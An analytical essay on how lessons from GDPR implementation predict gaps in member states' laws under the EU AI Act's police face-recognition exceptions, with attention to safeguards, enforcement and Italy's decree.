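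Records help people who end up in a criminal trial. From December 2027, Article 26(10) requires police to document each later identification in the relevant police file, according to SpringLex, a website that reproduces EU legislation. A defence lawyer who reads the file could then discover the search. The protester in *Glukhin* had no such record, because Russian law did not require police to document their use of face recognition.

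The European Court of Human Rights lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that it was used on them, if national law offers no effective remedy and they belong to a group that the law could affect. Under the GDPR, each member state decides whether an organisation can sue without acting for a particular person. The Law Enforcement Directive provides only for organisations acting at a person's request. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, including a campaign group whose members have not been subject to the system. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not give the group a right to a decision.

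## Which gaps in the AI Act does GDPR experience predict?

The GDPR's record suggests that member states will be clear on the AI Act's narrow questions, such as which offences justify live face recognition, but vague on broad ones, such as which safeguards a law must contain. The widest gaps will probably appear where a national law can remove a safeguard without replacing it, such as the requirement that a second person confirm a biometric match. The GDPR is a less reliable guide to live face recognition, because police need a national law before they can start using it and the Act sets most of the conditions.

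TIPIK Legal's study for the European Commission shows that all 26 states it covered had a clear rule on children's consent, but that their parliaments mostly left out the safeguards listed in Article 23(2) of the GDPR. Article 8 let each state choose the age, between 13 and 16, from which children can consent to online services using their data. By December 2019, nine of the states had kept the default of 16, three had chosen 15, six had chosen 14 and eight had chosen 13.

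Under Article 5(5) of the AI Act, a parliament chooses aims and offences from closed lists, but it must decide for itself how police request approval, who supervises them and how tightly to limit a search.

### Parliaments will copy the EU's wording

Germany and Denmark copied the phrase "substantial public interest" from the GDPR without defining it, and Italy and the Netherlands copied Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive. In the AI Act, the clause most exposed to such copying is the second permitted aim of live face recognition, which is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist attack. The Commission leaves the details of "imminent" to national law, and a parliament could repeat the word without defining it.

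Copying the Act's wording into national law saves work and is legally safe. A government that does so cannot easily go beyond the Act, whereas one that writes its own definition may spend months negotiating it and still make it too wide. Courts must also interpret the terms of an EU regulation the same way in every member state, so a parliament may narrow the police exception but may not redefine its terms to widen it. Repeating the Act's words is therefore harmless where they are already precise, but it does damage where the Act leaves something for the state to settle.

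Giannini and Tas give an example on Verfassungsblog. Article 5(2) lists factors to consider before a live search, such as the seriousness of the situation and the effects on people's rights, but does not specify who must consider them or when. If a national law only repeats the list, the officer who requests the search and the judge who approves it can each assume that the other has considered the effect on passers-by.

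Not every state copied the GDPR. Borg and Caruana (2024), in *Alternative Legal Bases for Processing Health Data for Scientific Research Purposes*, compared how eight countries had used Article 9(2)(j), which allows research with sensitive data on the basis of a law with suitable safeguards. They found that the laws varied and the safeguards were fragmented, but praised Ireland's health research regulations as comprehensive. The Irish regulations covered only health research, which probably made it easier to be specific. A law on police face recognition is similarly narrow, so the AI Act may lead to more laws like Ireland's than the GDPR's general clauses did.

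The prediction would fail if most of the laws that states send to the Commission under Article 5(5) contained criteria that the Act lacks, such as a definition of a substantial threat, a maximum search area or a minimum accuracy for the software. The laws are few and cover one subject, so researchers could compare them much more easily than the hundreds of scattered statutes that restrict GDPR rights.

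### Laws will grant powers but omit safeguards

TIPIK also found safeguards missing outside the restrictions under Article 23. Many states exempted journalists from parts of the GDPR, but only some of them required anyone to weigh privacy against press freedom in each case.

The police notice a power that parliament forgot to give them as soon as they need it, but a forgotten safeguard may go unnoticed until someone sues, and the authority has little reason to point it out. The ministry that drafts the law is often also responsible for the agency that will use it. The British interior ministry, for example, was the main user of the immigration exemption, and twice defended it in court while safeguards were missing.

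The most exposed clause in the AI Act is Article 14(5), which allows a law to waive the two-person check as disproportionate. Article 23(2) of the GDPR at least lists what a parliament should include in a law, and claimants can check the law against that list. Article 14(5) has no such list, so a law that simply waived the check would look complete.

The prediction would be wrong if a state kept the check, or if it limited the waiver to defined situations and required a substitute. For example, a law could let an officer working alone at a border post at night act on a match if a colleague reviews it the next morning. This would add little work, since the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that the system's logs could record the separate checks automatically. The two-person check does not apply until December 2027, so the first evidence will come from laws that states pass before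 then.

### Courts will make the corrections, years later

British campaigners sued over the immigration exemption in August 2018, and the missing safeguards entered the law in March 2024. If Italy's decree had a comparable defect that took as long to fix, the defect would remain in force until mid-2032.

Courts are slow partly because few people know enough to sue, and a government that loses can adopt a new text that is only slightly better.

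The exception in Article 5(1)(g) for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" is the clause most exposed to this delay. Police can rely on it without a national law, so campaigners have no statute to challenge. A case would probably have to begin with someone who discovers that police software sorted their photograph by apparent ethnicity. The national security exclusion is even harder to challenge in court, because intelligence services work in secret.

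Corrections by someone other than a judge would count against the prediction. Borg and Caruana called for an EU law setting common rules for research with health data, and the EU adopted one, the European Health Data Space regulation, in 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect. Lawmakers were much faster with the AI Act, rewriting its rule on sensitive data for bias testing in 2026, two years after adopting it and before the original had started to apply. But that change let more organisations use such data, while correcting a police exception would take a power away from governments, which have to agree to the change in the Council.

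### The rules will differ between countries

Member states diverged under the GDPR first in their national laws and then in enforcement. By the end of 2019, 21 states had added conditions for the use of genetic, biometric or health data under Article 9(4), while Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Slovakia and Sweden had not. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, which compares enforcement of the GDPR and the AI Act, reports that regulators imposed 2,208 fines in the GDPR's first three years. Germany, Spain and Italy accounted for just over half, while seven authorities imposed fewer than ten each.

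Regulators also disagreed about what the same words meant. Zhou describes how the Irish authority initially accepted that Meta could use people's data for personalised advertising because its contract with users required it. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled it. Judith Arnal of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, describes a later case in which the UK, whose law is broadly the same as the EU's, quickly decided that Meta could train AI on its users' public posts, while the EDPB took months to issue an opinion on the subject.

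The AI Act's third permitted aim for live face recognition, finding suspects, is the most exposed to differences in national law because Annex II names offences that each state defines for itself. Giannini and Tas note that EU lawmakers tried and failed to agree on a definition of rape for a 2024 directive, so what counts as rape still varies between states. They also note that Spain and Germany had written the crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court into national law, while Italy had not. An offence that national law does not punish cannot meet the four-year sentence threshold, so Italian police could not use that entry in Annex II unless the conduct also amounted to another listed offence, such as murder.

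Article 59 of the AI Act also uses a vague term from the GDPR, requiring sandbox projects that reuse personal data to serve a "substantial public interest". *EU digital laws mapping the interplays*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that states may disagree on whether Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR can justify using sensitive data in a sandbox.

Companies that operate across the EU press for uniform rules because differences cost them money. A police force works mainly in its own country, so it has much less reason to care whether a neighbouring state allows the same search. National rules can also differ without being vague, as with the Danish and German age limits for children, which are three years apart but both clear. Even when each law is clear, a traveller would have to know the law of each country to foresee when police may scan her face.

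If several national laws covered similar offences and named the same type of approving authority, that would be evidence against this prediction. The laws could become this similar if governments followed the Commission's guidelines or borrowed from the first states to legislate.

### If a state does nothing

The comparison between the two laws also depends on what happens when a parliament passes no law at all.

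| Clause | Result if there is no national law | Who has a reason to ask for one |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9(2)(g) | Nobody can use sensitive data on this ground, unless an EU law allows it | The organisation that wants the data |
| GDPR, Article 23 | People keep their full rights, unless an EU law restricts them | The authority that wants to refuse requests |
| AI Act, Article 5(5) | The ban on live identification by police continues | The police |
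| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people must confirm each match from December 2027, unless an EU law waives this | Police, border and asylum authorities |
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | None of the Act's rules apply to systems used exclusively for national security | The people affected by the system |

In the first four rows, people are protected if no law is passed, because an authority or company that wants an exception has to persuade a parliament to write one. Where national security is concerned, the lack of a law leaves people exposed, because whoever wants limits has to ask for them, and the people affected rarely know that they are affected. The GDPR record therefore suggests that governments will fill in the clauses their own authorities need, as loosely as courts allow, and will mostly leave the national security exclusion alone.

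When a country passes no law under a GDPR exception, people are less protected than the table suggests, because an organisation can look for another legal ground. Borg and Caruana found that researchers mostly rely on consent, although they consider it poorly suited to medical research. Patients may feel obliged to agree because they depend on the hospital for treatment. Police have no such alternative under the AI Act's ban on live identification, because the Act does not let them use people's consent in place of the missing law.

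The AI Act does not, however, require a national law for searches of recordings, so police can wait and search those instead. Even for live searches, Giannini and Tas worried that governments could use the Act to get around the Law Enforcement Directive, because the Act's preamble gives its Article 5 precedence over Article 10 of the directive. Police might then claim that the Act itself allows processing that national police law never authorised. Giannini and Tas do not accept that reading, and neither does the Commission.

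A ban that applies by default also needs someone to enforce it, as the six-month delay in switching off the cameras at Prague airport showed.

### Where the GDPR is a poor guide

The AI Act contains many of the safeguards that the GDPR left to national parliaments. If a parliament omitted the 24-hour deadline for urgent live searches, police would still have to meet it, because Article 5(3) binds them directly. Omitting safeguards should therefore do less harm in laws on live recognition than it did in laws under Article 23 of the GDPR. But national law still has to name the authority that approves searches, and a careless choice can weaken that safeguard.

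Zhou describes the GDPR as a fundamental rights law and the AI Act as a product safety law. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that people see EU rules on AI as grounded in rights largely because of the GDPR and European privacy law. Product rules should make the technology more uniform across the EU than the laws on its use. From December 2027, a company that sells new face recognition software to police in Sweden and Spain will have to meet the same documentation and human oversight requirements in both countries, but those requirements do not determine whether police needed to carry out a particular scan of a railway station.

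*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2024), an article on the draft AI Act, predicted that the Act would be hard to enforce because it relies on technology and on companies regulating themselves. The article drew on the parts of the GDPR that depend most on these two things. This matters for police exceptions because enforcing product rules takes technical skill, and a supervisor who cannot test the software has to accept the vendor's figures on false matches.

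The AI Act gives individuals fewer grounds to sue than the GDPR, which lets them claim compensation in court. The AI Act lets them complain to a supervisor but contains no right to compensation, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. Court rulings on the AI Act should therefore be rarer than rulings on the GDPR. However, a face search always involves personal data, so a claimant who discovers one can sue under data protection law and argue that police also broke the AI Act.

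Italy has partly filled this gap. Under the same decree that regulates police face recognition, someone harmed by an AI system can ask a judge to order access to technical documents, including those on human oversight (Studio Cataldi). If the rules were breached, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm, and the victim can sue near home and claim directly from the insurer (NT+ Diritto). The decree also makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to omit the safety or human oversight measures required for a high-risk system if this endangers people's lives or safety. It is unclear whether someone police stopped because of a false match could use the civil rules against the state.

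### Will the AI Act do better?

Zhou expects the AI Act to repeat some of the GDPR's weaknesses, because national authorities again do most of the enforcing, but she sees reasons for hope. Only the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities cannot contradict each other on them. Sorting AI systems by risk should help regulators focus their limited resources on the most dangerous ones. Maximum fines are also higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, compared with €20 million or 4% for the worst GDPR breaches.

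Most of these advantages do not apply to the security exceptions. The AI Office does not supervise police searches, and each state decides how far authorities can fine its own public bodies. The focus on risk does help, since police biometrics are on the high-risk list. Zhou also criticises the AI Act for lacking a one-stop shop, the GDPR's system for handling cross-border cases through a single lead authority, but this is less relevant here because a police search rarely needs one.

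Underfunding is a more serious problem. Zhou cites a 2022 EDPB survey in which 77% of data protection authorities considered their budgets insufficient. Germany's authorities had almost 1,200 staff, while those of Belgium, Croatia and Romania averaged about 50. Many states are now giving these authorities the job of supervising police AI as well.

Member states have been no faster to start implementing the AI Act than they were with the GDPR. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that 14 of the 27 had designated no authority by the deadline, and six still had none ten months later, in June 2026. Ten months after the GDPR took effect, Czechia, Greece, Portugal and Slovenia had no law implementing the clauses that TIPIK studied, and Hungary's was only partly in force. The comparison is rough because naming an authority is easier than writing a data protection act, but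 that difference makes the delay under the AI Act look worse.

Borg and Caruana think the GDPR's research exception could balance privacy and research better than consent does if a common EU law set out the safeguards. The AI Act's rule on bias testing takes this approach, setting six conditions that apply in every EU country. This suggests the AI Act will do better than the GDPR where EU lawmakers wrote the conditions themselves, but no better where the Act refers only to "Union or national law".

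### Italy's decree as a first test

Italy is the first state with a detailed law to check, but it may not be typical because governments that want to use live face recognition legislate early. Those that legislate later will also have seen the dispute in Italy.

The decree fits the distinction between narrow and broad questions. The June draft was exact about aims, offences and time limits, but it only repeated the Commission's vague wording on how strong the evidence against a suspect must be.

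Italy's safeguards only partly follow the GDPR pattern. Its rules on face databases go further than the Act, but it left the exception to the duty to delete data undefined. Another gap in the draft, which received less attention, concerned what suppliers may do with police data. A memorandum from the parliamentary hearings, published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), proposed rules on this, including a ban on building biometric data into AI models intended for other uses. Without such a ban, a company could delete the photographs on time but keep what its software had learned from them.

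Italy corrected its face recognition decree much faster than the GDPR record would suggest, and without court involvement. In late July a Commission spokesperson said that face recognition in publicly accessible spaces was a prohibited practice, and about a week later the cabinet approved a milder text. The new text no longer let police process spectators' faces before an offence had taken place. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes to the Commission's warning, although the governing parties had also been arguing over the decree.

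That speed was possible because the text was still a draft. The prosecutor's power to approve preventive searches survived, and only a new law or a court ruling can now change it. The outcome of a court case is hard to predict. Even one of the experts who criticised this power, in another memorandum published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), thought that European law makes prior control by a judge preferable but not compulsory. Hesse requires a judge to approve the same type of search, so two of the first laws on live recognition already differ on this safeguard.
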